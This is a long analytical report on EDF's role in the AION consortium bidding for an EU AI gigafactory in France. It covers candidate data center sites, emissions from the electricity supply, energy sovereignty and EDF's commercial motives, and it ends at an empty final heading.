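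The lease does not include electricity. EDF (2025) offered supply contracts to "those who wish", so a tenant could buy from a competitor instead. EDF also cannot easily reserve a site for AION, because in its latest call it promised to select the winner on "objective, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria" (EDF, 2026).

### Six sites in two years

EDF began this work before AION existed. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, it launched a project called Giga in October 2024 to use its land and grid connections to supply the largest cloud companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, EDF announced that it had identified four sites with a total of about 2 GW of available power.

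On 3 March, EDF opened the first two calls, one for Montereau and one for La Maxe and Richemont, both in the Moselle department in northeastern France. Companies had until 20 March to apply. EDF had not yet named the fourth site and planned to find two more by 2026. It has since reached its target of six.

| Site | Previous use | Planned power | Operator | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
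| Montereau, southeast of Paris | Coal plant, closed 2004 | Up to 700 MW | Opcore | Exclusive talks announced November 2025; waiting for permits |
| La Maxe, Moselle | 500 MW power station, closed 2015 | Not known | None known | Call opened March 2025 |
| Richemont, Moselle | Gas-fired plant, closed 2010 | Not known | None known | Call opened March 2025 |
| Loire-sur-Rhône, near Lyon | 250 MW coal plant, closed 2005 | 330 MW | Eclairion | Selected by June 2026; feasibility studies |
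| Bouchain, near Valenciennes | 250 MW coal plant, closed 2015 | 400 MW | SoftBank | Preferred bidder since about June 2026; studies before lease |
| Creys-Mépieu, east of Lyon | "Former industrial site" | Not known | None known | Call opened July 2026 |

The original announcement covered 2 GW at four sites. Montereau's 700 MW would leave about 1.3 GW for the other three. Since EDF has given no figure for La Maxe or Richemont, it is hard to say how much of the 2 GW is still available.

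EDF chose SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, for a 400 MW data center at Bouchain. The coal plant there produced only 250 MW, so its old grid connection would probably be too small. According to BeBeez's *EDF selects SoftBank and Eclairion to deliver AI data center projects* (2026), the site also has a 585 MW gas-fired plant that is still running. That plant needs its own connection, but when it runs, it could supply much of the data center's demand locally and reduce the load on more distant power lines.

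At 400 MW, the Bouchain project is just large enough for the fast-track connection procedure. RTE does not name Bouchain among its four fast-track projects, but it lists one at Escaudain, a few kilometers away, which may be the same project.

**Loire-sur-Rhône.** Eclairion, a French company founded in 2024, is already developing a data center outside Paris that will house computers for Mistral. BeBeez gives the capacity of Eclairion's project near Lyon as 330 MW in one place and as 350 MW of IT capacity in another. A total of 330 MW would be too small for the fast-track grid connection, but 350 MW of computing equipment would need a connection of about 390–410 MW, close to the threshold.

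**Creys-Mépieu.** The municipality is known for Superphénix, an experimental nuclear reactor that last ran in 1996. EDF describes the land on offer only as a former industrial site, so it is unclear whether it belonged to the reactor. Companies had to ask to take part by 30 July 2026, the day EuroHPC opened the gigafactory tender. If AION had wanted the site, it would have had to apply before it knew the final requirements.

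EDF now seems to treat data center land as a lasting business. In November 2026 it was about to create a unit called "Opérateur patrimonial foncier", roughly "land asset operator", within DTEAM, its thermal power division. The unit would mainly prepare old thermal sites for data centers, according to La Lettre's *EDF prépare ses terrains pour les data centers* (2026).

### Montereau

Montereau is the largest of the projects whose size is known, and the only one with an operator linked to AION. The site covers about 20 hectares in Vernou-la-Celle-sur-Seine and La Grande-Paroisse, some 75 km from Paris. EDF closed the coal plant in 2004 but still runs two gas turbines in the area, with a combined capacity of 370 MW.

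James Chéron, a regional politician, revealed in late July 2025 that Opcore had won the call, according to BeBeez's *OpCore to develop data center on EDF-owned land outside Paris* (2025). Opcore, an AION partner, is a joint venture between Iliad and the investment firm InfraVia. It began as Scaleway's data center business and still houses Scaleway's computers.

On 17 November 2025, EDF and Opcore announced exclusive negotiations over a data center of "several hundred megawatts". Opcore would invest about €4 billion and use the fast-track connection procedure. The companies planned to start operating the data center in 2027. *EDF, OpCore to develop 4-billion-euro data centre in France* (Kacher, 2025) gives that date for a first phase only.

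The 700 MW that press reports often give for Opcore's project is the most its power connection could supply. Opcore probably plans to build less at first. Ardian and Verne expect to pay about €10 million per megawatt for their campus near Paris, excluding chips. At that price, €4 billion would build 400 MW.

Opcore's overall plans suggest a similar or smaller figure. In August 2026, Iliad's chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, said Opcore was aiming for 400 MW across Europe, most of it still to be built (Marchandon and Latrache, 2026, *French telco Iliad's core profit rises 2% on Italy strength*). A year earlier, Opcore's existing sites and projects under development totalled about 131 MW. If the target includes them, about 270 MW is left for Montereau and any other new site.

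For the EU tender, AION's main site would need a connection of 133–141 MW in phase 2, about a fifth of what Montereau could receive.

Permits are now the main obstacle. Montereau is the larger of two French sites for AI computing that Iliad says it has secured (Musset, 2026, *Data centers IA*). The company has the land and access to power, but not the permits. Reynaud expects to wait "two to two and a half years" before construction can begin on a site of this size, even if nobody challenges the project in court (Bada, 2026, *Free perd patience face à l'administration française*). One requirement is a survey of plants and animals across all four seasons, which alone can take up to a year. In January, Reynaud had spoken of waits of up to three years and asked for simpler procedures on old industrial sites that already have a grid connection.

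The fast track does not shorten this stage. It may add a risk, because a company must obtain its building permit within 16 months of signing its commitment with RTE. Opcore would have to do much of the environmental work before signing, or it could lose the capacity. It is unclear whether Opcore has signed.

Bada still mentions the hope of a first start in 2027, but this is hard to reconcile with Reynaud's estimate. The date depends on when the wait for permits began, which Iliad has not made clear. The table assumes that building and equipping a first hall takes 12 to 18 months.

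| If the wait began in | Construction could start | First computers could run |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (Opcore chosen) | July 2027 – January 2028 | July 2028 – July 2029 |
| November 2025 (exclusive talks) | November 2027 – May 2028 | November 2028 – November 2029 |
| August 2026 (Reynaud's statement) | August 2028 – February 2029 | August 2029 – August 2030 |

Opcore would miss 2027 in every case. Montereau would meet AION's likely deadline of late 2028 only if the procedure began in 2025 and almost everything went well. The site looks much more realistic for phase 2 of the gigafactory.

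EDF's sites save developers time, but the wait for permits is now long enough to use up much of it. EDF said in 2025 that the sites would save "several years", and a company that already has access to up to 700 MW has avoided the longest queues for grid connections around Paris.

### Is Montereau part of AION?

The most direct published link between AION and any EDF site is a LeMagIT journalist's expectation that the gigafactory would "probably" include Opcore's data center at Montereau.

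There are good reasons to share it. Iliad owns Scaleway and half of Opcore, so it would naturally prefer to put Scaleway's share of the gigafactory in an Opcore building. In the November 2025 announcement of the Montereau talks, InfraVia's chief executive, Vincent Levita, also listed "gigafactories" among the infrastructure that needs fast access to low-carbon energy.

The amounts also match. Iliad is ready to put €4 billion into AION if the EU selects the French bid, and Opcore's investment at Montereau is about €4 billion. If this is the same money, a win for AION would bring little new investment from Iliad and would mainly decide who uses a data center that Opcore already planned to build. The money would also go mostly into the building and its power supply, so AION would still have to find funding for the chips. But the two pledges may be separate, since Opcore shares its costs with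 InfraVia and announced Montereau without making the project depend on the EU tender.

Other evidence counts against a link between Montereau and AION, or at least shows that the companies have kept their options open. EDF and Opcore did not mention AION when they announced their talks, although it had existed for five months. The joint press release on AION of May 2026 names no site. Bada's report of what Reynaud said about the Montereau project in August, after the tender had opened, does not mention AION either.

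Some press coverage has made EDF's role look more settled than it is. Reuters mentioned EDF's land programme as background in its report on AION's launch. Techzine, drawing on Reuters, put the same information under the heading "EDF helps with power connections". The May release does not mention grid connections, which are RTE's responsibility, but Techzine's readers could easily conclude that EDF would find or connect sites for the consortium.

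EDF's choices since May also suggest that it gives AION no priority. Within two weeks of the consortium's launch, EDF announced SoftBank as its preferred bidder for Bouchain, and in July it opened the call for Creys-Mépieu to any qualified company. Of the three developers it has chosen, only Opcore has a known link to AION. Reynaud has suggested favouring European companies for such sites, which would help Iliad, but EDF has not adopted the idea.

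EDF is negotiating a lease at Montereau with Opcore, an AION partner half-owned by one of the consortium's members. EDF has not promised the consortium this site or any other. If Opcore used Montereau for the gigafactory, EDF would be the landlord and might also supply the electricity, but it could do both without being a member of AION.

### The other sites named for AION

LeMagIT also named data centers belonging to Orange and to Verne, which plans the 500 MW campus near Paris with Ardian.

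More recently, in July 2026, Orange announced a joint venture with Morrison, a New Zealand infrastructure investor, in which each would own half. CNA's *Orange, Morrison plan French data centre venture to meet AI demand* (2026) reports a target of 400 MW, nearly ten times Orange's current capacity, and a €3 billion investment programme. The partners have so far agreed only to negotiate exclusively with each other. They hope to sign the deal by the end of 2026 and complete it in early 2027.

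Orange would contribute five data centers on four campuses: Aubervilliers and Chevilly-Larue, just outside Paris, Chartres to the southwest, and Val-de-Reuil in Normandy. Aubervilliers is in Plaine Commune, an area north of Paris where Clubic reports some of the longest waits for a grid connection, so Orange may find it easier to expand at Chartres and Val-de-Reuil. At Amilly, near Chartres, Orange's venture with Morrison is adding four server rooms, two of which are already in use, according to Telecompaper's *Orange-Morrison venture moves ahead with French data centre expansion plan*.

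Montereau, the Verne campus and Orange's sites could together reach 1.6 GW, well above AION's ultimate aim of 1 GW. The consortium could use less than that total, because Opcore may build far less than 700 MW and all three operators have other customers.

Orange's 400 MW would average only 100 MW per campus, so Orange would have to concentrate its expansion on one campus to provide the single large site the tender requires for phase 2. Montereau and the Verne campus are better suited to be that site.

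An existing building may be enough for phase 1. EuroHPC's minimum of 25,000 H100-equivalents would take about 3,700 of AMD's MI455X chips. These would draw 9 MW, plus power for other equipment and cooling. Orange has about 40 MW in France today, and Opcore has six data centers in and around Paris, but both would need free space with cooling suitable for AI chips. In 2025, Opcore was also planning a 100 MW data center in the Paris region, which would match the first phase that Scaleway's Damien Lucas described.

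AION could therefore start in one of its members' or partners' existing data centers by the end of 2028 and move the EU's share to Montereau or the Verne campus for phase 2, as the tender allows. It would then not need any EDF land to open, and might never need any if it chose the Verne campus for phase 2.

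## Low-carbon and sovereign: what the two claims cover

EDF puts its carbon intensity, the CO₂ emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, at 26.5 grams for 2025. A one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year would use 8.76 TWh and, at that rate, cause about 0.23 million tonnes (Mt) of emissions, which is very little for so much electricity. But EDF's figure is an average, and France exports a lot of power that replaces gas and coal elsewhere. If AION used power that would otherwise be exported, European emissions could rise by roughly seven to fifteen times that 0.23 Mt.

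### Average emissions

EDF's figure of 26.5 grams covers the whole group, including gas-fired power stations in Italy and oil-fired ones in French overseas territories. A data center on the mainland would draw on the French grid, which is cleaner. According to RTE, French power stations emitted 19.6 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2025. The figure for electricity consumed in France, which accounts for imports and exports, was 20.0 grams. Life-cycle figures are higher because they also include mining, transport and construction.

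| Basis | Grams per kWh | Emissions for 8.76 TWh, Mt a year |
|---|---|---|
| French nuclear power, life cycle | 7 | 0.06 |
| French generation, direct emissions | 19.6 | 0.17 |
| EDF group, 2025 | 26.5 | 0.23 |
| French generation, life cycle | 29.0 | 0.25 |
| European average | 175 | 1.5 |
| Modern gas-fired power station, life cycle | 389 | 3.4 |

AION can fairly call its electricity low-carbon on any of the French figures, and this also holds hour by hour. The carbon intensity of French electricity consumption was below 15 grams per kilowatt-hour almost half the time in 2025 and never exceeded 58 grams, even when demand was high.

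### What an extra gigawatt would change

An average divides existing emissions among all customers. The marginal effect is the change in emissions when one more customer arrives, which depends on what would otherwise have happened to the electricity.

Suppose that without AION, France would have exported all 8.76 TWh, and each kilowatt-hour would have replaced one from a modern gas-fired power station abroad. French reactors would produce the same amount either way, but with AION the gas plants would have to produce 8.76 TWh more. At 389 grams per kilowatt-hour, emissions would rise by 3.4 Mt a year, almost a third of what all French power stations emitted in 2025. AION's 100 MW first phase would add a tenth as much.

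The real figure is probably lower, because EDF sometimes turns its reactors down for lack of buyers. Electricity from a reactor that would otherwise have run at lower power adds almost no emissions. This applies to less than half the consumption of a data center that runs day and night. If it applied to half, and the other half would otherwise have replaced gas-fired power, AION would add 1.7 Mt.

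RTE's estimate of the emissions avoided by exports falls within this range. It calculates that French exports prevented almost 27 Mt of emissions in 2025, nearly half of them in Italy. That is about 290 grams per kilowatt-hour, so diverting 8.76 TWh of exports to AION would cancel some 2.6 Mt of the savings. RTE compares the average French and foreign carbon intensities in each hour, and warns that this method ignores how a change in trade would affect which power stations run.

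Total emissions might rise by less than 3.4 Mt because of the EU's emissions trading system. Power stations must surrender an allowance for each tonne of CO₂ they emit, and the EU limits the number of allowances, so if Italian gas plants needed more, other companies would have fewer. But the EU adjusts the supply of allowances over time, so the cap may not offset the whole increase.

The climate benefit of putting the data center in France also depends on where else it might go. In May 2026, Mistral's Arthur Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry that France was a far better place to build than Texas because its electricity is mostly nuclear (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). French electricity does have lower average emissions than Texan electricity. But if a data center in Texas makes a local gas plant run more, and one in France makes an Italian gas plant run more, the effect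 on the climate is similar.

France has a real advantage when EDF cannot export its surplus, either because the power lines to neighboring countries are full or because those countries already have too much electricity. The advantage would also grow if AION's demand led someone to build a wind farm or keep open a reactor that would otherwise have closed.

### What certificates and contracts prove

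A guarantee of origin, often called a certificate of origin, is an electronic document that certifies how a producer generated one megawatt-hour of electricity. EU countries must issue guarantees for renewable electricity if producers ask, and may issue them for nuclear power. Producers can sell the guarantees separately from the electricity. A supplier that wants to call its electricity renewable buys guarantees and cancels them so that nobody else can use them.

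AION would need 8.76 million certificates a year to cover a gigawatt. They would prove that power stations somewhere in the system had produced that much electricity from the stated source, but not that the stations were running at the same time as the data center, because a certificate remains usable for months. AION could cover its consumption on a January night with certificates from a solar farm's output the previous summer.

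A nuclear allocation contract is better evidence than a certificate that EDF sold the customer nuclear power, but EDF would have run the same reactors without the contract. Neither an allocation contract nor a certificate from an existing power station changes the marginal estimate much, though a contract that pays for a new wind or solar farm could.

### Diesel, water and nuclear waste

Data centers usually have diesel generators for power cuts. EuroHPC asks for 48–72 hours of backup, and generating a gigawatt from diesel for 72 hours would emit about 67,000 tonnes of CO₂, based on RTE's emissions figure for oil-fired power stations. Such a long cut is very unlikely. Testing the generators for the equivalent of ten hours a year at full power would emit about 9,000 tonnes, or 4% of the 0.23 Mt.

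Diesel would matter more if AION accepted a flexible grid connection and ran its generators whenever RTE cut its supply. Running them for 100 hours a year would add 93,000 tonnes, or 40%, to annual emissions and pollute the local air. Pausing some of the computing during those cuts would be cleaner.

A reactor with cooling towers evaporates roughly 2–3 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. If all of AION's electricity came from such reactors, they would evaporate 18–26 million cubic meters a year. Coastal reactors use seawater instead. The data center's own water consumption depends on how it is cooled. Evaporative cooling often takes 1–2 liters per kilowatt-hour, while a closed loop with dry coolers takes very little. AION has not said which it would use.

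**Nuclear waste.** EDF removes roughly 1,000–1,200 tonnes of spent fuel from its reactors each year. Based on 2025 output, generating 8.76 TWh of nuclear electricity produces about 23–28 tonnes. France reprocesses most of its spent fuel to recover uranium and plutonium. This leaves highly radioactive waste, for which the country does not yet have a permanent repository. Most of this water use and waste would occur even without AION, because the reactors would supply other customers.

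### What "sovereign" electricity means

France built most of its reactors for energy sovereignty, as RTE notes, and low emissions were a side effect. The reactors reduced the country's need for imported oil and coal, but they run on imported uranium.

Official statistics do not show this dependence because they count nuclear energy as domestic production. *Conjoncture énergétique* puts France's energy independence rate at 57.9% for the last quarter of 2025, with nuclear energy providing 325 TWh of the 369 TWh produced domestically. The nuclear figure measures the heat from the reactors, which is about three times the electricity they produce. If nuclear energy counted as imported, domestic production would cover about 7% of French energy consumption.

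Neither percentage describes the risk well. France closed its last uranium mine in 2001 and now buys uranium from several countries, including Kazakhstan, Canada and Niger. But reactors need little uranium for the energy they produce. AION's 8.76 TWh would take around 160–190 tonnes of natural uranium a year. That is easy to store, so EDF can keep enough fuel for years, whereas a country that depends on gas can usually store only a few months' supply. French reactors kept running when Niger's military government took over a mine run by the French nuclear fuel company Orano.

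Most uranium needs enrichment before it can go into a reactor, to raise the share of the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Orano, which is mostly state-owned, enriches uranium at Tricastin in southern France. EDF has also bought enrichment services abroad, including from Russia. Russia is hardest to replace for uranium recovered from spent fuel, because it has had the only industrial plant able to convert that uranium for re-enrichment.

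| Part of the claim | Situation | What EDF's membership of AION secures |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the supplier | The French state owns EDF | A state-owned member, but no supply contract |
| Location of the reactors | All 57 are in France | Nothing extra: any French data center uses the same grid |
| Uranium | Imported | Nothing |
| Enrichment | Partly in France, partly abroad | Nothing |
| AI chips | Mostly American designs, made in Asia | Nothing |
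| Software and operation | Depends on AION's other members and its customers | Nothing |

EDF's membership therefore adds little sovereignty beyond what any French site would give AION. A long-term contract with EDF would at least give AION a supplier that no foreign company could buy without the French state's agreement, but AION could sign one even if EDF were not in the consortium.

Besides secure electricity, the consortium's members promise "complete control over the AI value chain – from hardware to open source software". Bull's chief executive, Emmanuel Le Roux, more cautiously promised a "mostly European supply chain". Even that will be hard to achieve for AI chips, the most expensive part of the project. Scaleway uses Nvidia and AMD chips in its new Scandinavian clusters. AION's partners include two French chip designers, SiPearl and VSORA, but designers like these rely on factories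 in Asia.

The US government controls exports of advanced chips, so it could restrict a French data center's access to replacements or to the chips it needs to expand. Using American chips does not let the US government switch the data center off at will. Open-source software reduces dependence on software suppliers, because users can inspect it and keep running it if a supplier withdraws.

Sovereignty also depends on who the customers are. Open Future points out that services run by large global customers in a gigafactory may be exempt from EuroHPC's sovereignty conditions. An American cloud company in an AION building would use French electricity but could remain subject to American law, including the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from such companies even when it is stored in Europe.

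### Who should get French electricity

Mensch wants European companies to have priority. He made the case to the parliamentary inquiry on 12 May and again at the G7 lunch on 17 June, where his audience included Emmanuel Macron and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan reported in July.

According to the Assemblée nationale record, he said that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $10 billion a year over five years and can bring in about $20 billion a year. Electricity is about 10% of the cost. If Europe supplies only the electricity, he argued, 90% of the value goes elsewhere and pays for research there. He also warned that the companies with the most capital would take France's surplus electricity within two years, before European firms had enough customers to justify building. He asked for faster permits and reserved energy capacity.

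The 10% figure is realistic, since electricity at €60 per megawatt-hour would make up about 9% of AION's combined electricity and equipment costs. But Mensch overstates how much a European operator could keep. If computing equipment makes up about 70% of the cost, some $7 billion a year would go mostly to foreign chipmakers regardless of who runs the data center. A European operator would still have a gross margin of about $10 billion a year, which is a strong reason to care who runs it.

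Two years is also too short for new data centers to consume the whole surplus, but developers could reserve it much sooner. They have already secured 21 GW of grid connections, twice the average power that France exported in 2025.

The government has so far prioritized attracting investment. Macron regularly praises French electricity to investors as low-carbon, abundant and competitive, according to GreenUnivers' *L'énergie, le nerf de la guerre pour les data centers* (2026). SoftBank has pledged up to €75 billion for data centers in France, including €35 billion for initial projects in the north. EDF chose SoftBank for the Bouchain site there.

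There are good reasons for this policy. France has electricity to sell now, and EDF earns as much from a foreign customer as from a French one. Turning SoftBank away would not give Mistral or AION the money to build in its place. Mensch himself told the inquiry that no European investors could finance sites costing tens of billions of euros. He defended the role of MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, at Campus IA in Fouju, where Mistral has a very small stake and large cloud companies will get part of the capacity. He therefore objects more to foreign companies controlling the computing and keeping its profits than to foreign capital.

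Business is divided too. Stan reports that Schneider Electric, an AION partner, and Business France, the state agency that promotes foreign investment, support welcoming foreign investors. The head of the public investment bank Bpifrance has suggested reserving about 20% for European users as a compromise.

Some politicians want to go further. François Ruffin, a left-wing candidate in the 2027 presidential election, argues that most of the value created by these data centers goes to the United States, while France provides land, water, electricity and lower taxes (Nous Président !'s *Plan DATA CENTERS* (2026)). In Cyrielle Chatelain's *Tout comprendre NUMERIQUE*, the inquiry's rapporteur calls for an immediate moratorium on data centers that do not contribute to French sovereignty. Marine Le Pen would require anyone building a 1 GW data center to add another of 250 MW, a fifth of the combined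 capacity, that a public body could rent out (Loupia (2026), *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*).

Giving European AI companies priority would not help manufacturers that need the same electricity to stop burning fossil fuels. LeMagIT reports that The Shift Project has raised this concern.

### The legal limits

Mensch acknowledged at the hearing that EU law does not currently allow France to reserve electricity for European companies, because access rests on a principle of neutrality. RTE's planned "first ready, first served" system follows this principle, since it does not take nationality into account.

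A nationality rule would also be difficult to define. EU treaties prohibit discrimination between companies from different member states, so France could not favor French companies over German ones. A company set up under a member state's law and based in the EU generally has the same right to do business across the bloc, whoever owns it, so an American cloud company's Irish or French subsidiary would normally qualify. Competition law also restricts EDF's use of such a rule, as it restricts the discounts EDF can offer.

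France has more freedom to act in other ways. It can review some foreign investments in sensitive technologies and attach conditions. When it chooses sites for the fast-track grid procedure, it could favor projects that offer computing time to researchers or public services, as long as it applied the same criteria to everyone. Public bodies can also require protection from foreign laws when they buy computing services. Mistral's head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told the inquiry that European preference in public purchasing, then under discussion in Brussels, could create opportunities for European companies.

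### How AION uses the argument

AION has not asked for reserved electricity, but its members present it as the kind of customer that Mensch wants France to favor. Iliad's Thomas Reynaud said in May that "Europe cannot allow itself to depend on infrastructure designed, financed and operated elsewhere". The EU programme is a more practical way to avoid that dependence than a nationality rule, because public bodies would buy computing time from the consortium without changing anyone's access to the grid.

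Other developers make the same claim. Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Britain, said its planned 1 GW project with the French government would use nuclear power to strengthen France's "digital sovereignty", according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. AION has a better case if its members own and operate the computers and sell most of the capacity to European users. At full size, it would need commercial customers for about 860 MW, and it has not said how much of that it would reserve for European users.

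## Why EDF joined

EDF says it joined AION because competitive, low-carbon French electricity is an advantage for AI infrastructure and because it wants to contribute to a European project in France. This explains why EDF would like the bid to succeed, but a company can support a bid without joining it. The obvious commercial explanation for its membership has four premises:

1. EDF can produce more electricity than it sells.
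2. A gigafactory would add steady demand.
3. AION would buy its electricity from EDF.
4. EDF is more likely to make that sale as a member than as an outside supplier.

There is good evidence that EDF has electricity to spare, and AI data centers use power fairly steadily. But AION has not promised to buy from EDF, and EDF could sell to whichever project wins without joining the consortium.

### What a gigafactory would be worth to EDF

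EDF expects its reactors to produce less electricity in 2026 than they could, partly because it lacks buyers. Presenting EDF's *2026 Half-year results* on 31 July 2026, chief executive Bernard Fontana said that getting customers to switch to electricity is "important for EDF because we have fixed costs". A reactor needs the same staff and almost the same maintenance at reduced power as at full power, so selling more electricity adds much more to revenue than to costs.

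A 1 GW data center with a load factor of 80% would use about 7 TWh a year, worth €420 million at €60 per megawatt-hour (MWh). EDF's gain would be smaller, because it could have sold more than half of that electricity to other buyers. If they paid the same price, the gain would be at most about €210 million a year before fuel costs, or €21 million for AION's 100 MW first phase. EDF's revenue in 2025 was €113.3 billion.

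The demand also has to be new. Opcore announced its Montereau data center without making it depend on the EU tender. If AION moved into that building, EDF might sell no more electricity than it would have sold to Opcore's other customers.

EDF could gain more from the effect on prices. When demand rises, expensive power stations set the wholesale price more often, and EDF earns the higher price on everything it sells once older contracts expire. On 360 TWh of nuclear output, an increase of €1 per MWh would then bring in €360 million a year. The energy regulator CRE estimates that the wind and solar farms built since 2020 lowered the 2025 price by about €20 per MWh, so a gigawatt of new demand could plausibly raise the price by €1.

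French households and manufacturers would pay for that increase, and EDF would benefit from it even if a competitor supplied AION. EDF therefore has a reason to want large data centers in France, whoever supplies them. This may help explain why it lets tenants on its land choose another electricity supplier, although competition law also gives it a good reason to do so.

### Would AION buy from EDF?

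AION would probably buy at least some of its electricity from EDF, which produces most of France's power and is the only company that can offer a share of its nuclear fleet. But the consortium may not sign a supply contract itself. If it uses data centers run by Opcore, Orange and Verne, each operator could choose its own supplier, and those with existing buildings already have one.

EDF also has competitors. In its half-year results, ENGIE (2026), another large French energy company, told investors it was "developing rapidly in delivering power to data centers". GreenUnivers reports that renewable electricity producers are also starting to work with computing companies, citing a June framework agreement between Policloud and CloudGrid Energy. A competitor that won AION's business might still buy some of the power from EDF on the wholesale market. EDF would then earn the market price but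 lose the retail margin and the long-term customer.

### Membership is not needed to make the sale

Data4 and TotalEnergies signed nuclear allocation contracts without forming a consortium with EDF. H4 Fos, a company planning a synthetic aviation fuel plant in the south of France, did the same in July 2026.

EDF had built up a business with data centers before it joined AION. By February 2025, it had a director, Stéphane Raison, in charge of attracting large electricity users, according to its announcement of its first sites. Its calls for expressions of interest now cover more than 2 GW, including 500 MW at Creys-Mépieu, according to its press release on *2026 half-year results* (2026). EDF is also setting up a fund to prepare more ready-to-use sites for developers.

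When Fontana summarized this work in July, he mentioned Eclairion, SoftBank and Creys-Mépieu, but not AION, which EDF had joined ten weeks earlier. The gigafactory's first phase would use much less power than SoftBank's planned 400 MW site at Bouchain, so it is probably not one of EDF's most important data center projects.

Membership could still help EDF sell power to AION. EDF may learn early how much power AION needs, where and from what date, and it can argue for sites that suit it. But EU competition law limits how far EDF could use its membership to get special terms, and neither EDF nor AION has described EDF's role this way.

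EDF more likely joined to help bring a gigafactory to France. It would benefit from the extra electricity demand whoever supplied the power, and joining probably cost very little, so even a small improvement in AION's chances could justify membership. This explanation is also an inference, but it does not require EDF to have an advantage over other suppliers.

### Other possible motives

AION might serve several other EDF interests. Each is well documented, but EDF has not given any of them as a reason for joining, so their connection with AION is an inference.

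EDF's most important reason for joining is to gain long-term customers. By the end of June 2026, it had signed long-term contracts for up to 21 TWh a year, some lasting as long as 18 years. A year earlier, EDF (2025) reported almost 16 TWh, but that figure included 12 letters of intent and only two allocation contracts. In July 2026, EDF agreed to sell Exeltium, a group of industrial buyers, another 15.6 TWh between October 2026 and April 2034, or about 2 TWh a year. AION's full gigawatt would add 7 TWh a year, a third of the June total, but its first phase would add only 0.7 TWh a year.

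These contracts make EDF's revenue less dependent on market prices while it is investing heavily. In the first half of 2026, lower prices cut operating profit before depreciation at its French generation and supply business by €1.0 billion. EDF invested €11.4 billion in the same period, about a third of it in new reactors, and had net debt of €51.5 billion.

EDF has agreed with the British government on a price of £70.50 per MWh for the output of its Sizewell B reactor from 2035 to 2055. It plans to invest £800 million in extending the reactor's life. EDF would like similar certainty about prices in France, where it is preparing to build six EPR2 reactors.

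AION cannot influence EDF's final investment decision on the EPR2s, which is due by the end of 2026, while AION's bid is not due until 4 February 2027. Allocation contracts also cover only existing reactors. A ten-year contract starting in late 2028 would end in late 2038, about when EDF plans to start the first EPR2. AION could help EDF earn steady revenue during construction, but it has not committed to buying any electricity from the new reactors.

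EDF can also earn rent from its land. Its new land unit is meant to put unused sites "to profitable use", according to La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026), but the rent is likely to be small compared with electricity sales. At an illustrative rent of €20 per square meter a year, the 20 hectares at Montereau would bring in €4 million annually. A 400 MW data center there would use about €168 million worth of electricity a year at €60 per MWh and an 80% load factor. EDF would receive the rent from Opcore whether or not AION used the building.

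The French state, EDF's only shareholder, wants France to attract AI companies and has pledged to buy computing time from a French gigafactory. Fontana described EDF's data center sites as part of a plan launched by the president. EDF is unlikely to have joined without the government's approval, but there is no public evidence that the government asked it to.

The state wants cheap electricity for AI companies, but as a shareholder it also wants EDF to make a profit. EDF paid it a dividend of €1 billion for 2025. If EDF gave AION a discount, the state would bear part of the cost.

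EDF's relationship with Iliad may also have played a part. When EDF joined the consortium in May 2026, it had spent six months in exclusive talks over Montereau with Opcore, which Iliad half-owns. EDF therefore knew Iliad's plans for large data centers well, and joining the bid was a cheap way to support a likely tenant and customer.

### Why in May 2026

EDF joined the bid less than five months after the end of ARENH, the scheme for its regulated sales to competing suppliers. Since ARENH ended, EDF has had to find its own buyers for all its nuclear output. In each of the past two years, it signed medium-term contracts for 15–18 TWh a year, and in the first half of 2026 it signed for another 8 TWh.

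GreenUnivers reports that the government had also just launched a national plan to increase electricity use. EDF put €350 million into its own programme with the same aim. Most of the programme's examples concern heating, vehicles and factories, but it also includes the fund for data center sites.

The date of the EU tender mattered too. EuroHPC had planned to open it in May but postponed it until July, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. AION's members therefore presented themselves in May, when they might have expected the tender to open. If EDF had waited for the opening, the other members would have had more time to settle the energy part of the bid without EDF.

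EDF had more reason to look for customers in May than it has now. In spring, French electricity was plentiful and prices were often low. By November, the forward price for 2027 was €113 per MWh, so EDF could sell its output profitably without AION. But AION would not need much electricity before late 2028, when prices may have fallen again.

### What AION gains

EDF's membership makes AION's energy argument easier to believe. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, argued in December 2025 that the EU should concentrate gigafactories in countries with the cleanest and cheapest power (CEPS, 2025). AION can make that case for France with the country's main electricity producer among its members, and banks may find the project's electricity costs easier to assess.

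EDF has not promised any grid connections, which are RTE's decision, although NEI Magazine lists "direct high-voltage grid connections" among EDF's contributions.

EDF could help most by offering a supply contract that took effect only if AION won. It has already accepted a similar condition in its allocation contract with H4 Fos, which depends on H4 Fos building its plant. The contract would give AION a firmer basis for the computing price it offers the EU, and AION would owe EDF nothing if it lost. There is no evidence that AION has signed one.

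EDF could also buy computing time. It runs large simulations of its reactors, and NEI Magazine reports that bids must include commitments from business users. EDF has not said whether it will be one of them.

### What EDF risks

As long as EDF contributes only its name and advice, it risks little more than staff time and some embarrassment if the bid fails. Guaranteeing a fixed electricity price would be much riskier. The table shows how much revenue EDF would give up in a year if it promised electricity at €60 per MWh to a data center running at full load and the market price turned out higher.

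| Average market price, €/MWh | Revenue forgone at 100 MW, € million | Revenue forgone at 1 GW, € million |
|---|---|---|
| 113 (forward price for 2027) | 46 | 464 |
| 276 (average spot price in 2022) | 189 | 1,892 |

If EDF also guaranteed the volume, it would have to deliver even when its reactors stopped. In a year like 2022, it might have to buy some of the electricity at €276 and sell it to AION at €60. An allocation contract would leave most of this risk with AION. A contract based on the H4 Fos model would carry a smaller risk for EDF. It would have to plan for a customer that might never need the power, but it could sell the electricity on the market if the project failed.

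AION might also ask EDF for money. LeMagIT reports that each partner will have to contribute on top of the EU funding, although only Iliad has named a large sum. A 5% share of the €10 billion budget would cost EDF €500 million. EDF could afford that, but Fontana told reporters in July that the company was focused on cash. It is also selling its renewable energy business in the United States and Canada for about $4.2 billion. A large investment in AION would not fit well with that focus, so EDF is more likely to offer electricity, land or expertise.

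EDF also faces a political risk. It sells electricity both to data centers and to the factories that compete with them for grid capacity, so critics could blame it for helping one at the expense of the other, especially if prices stay high.

### EDF's link to the rival French bid

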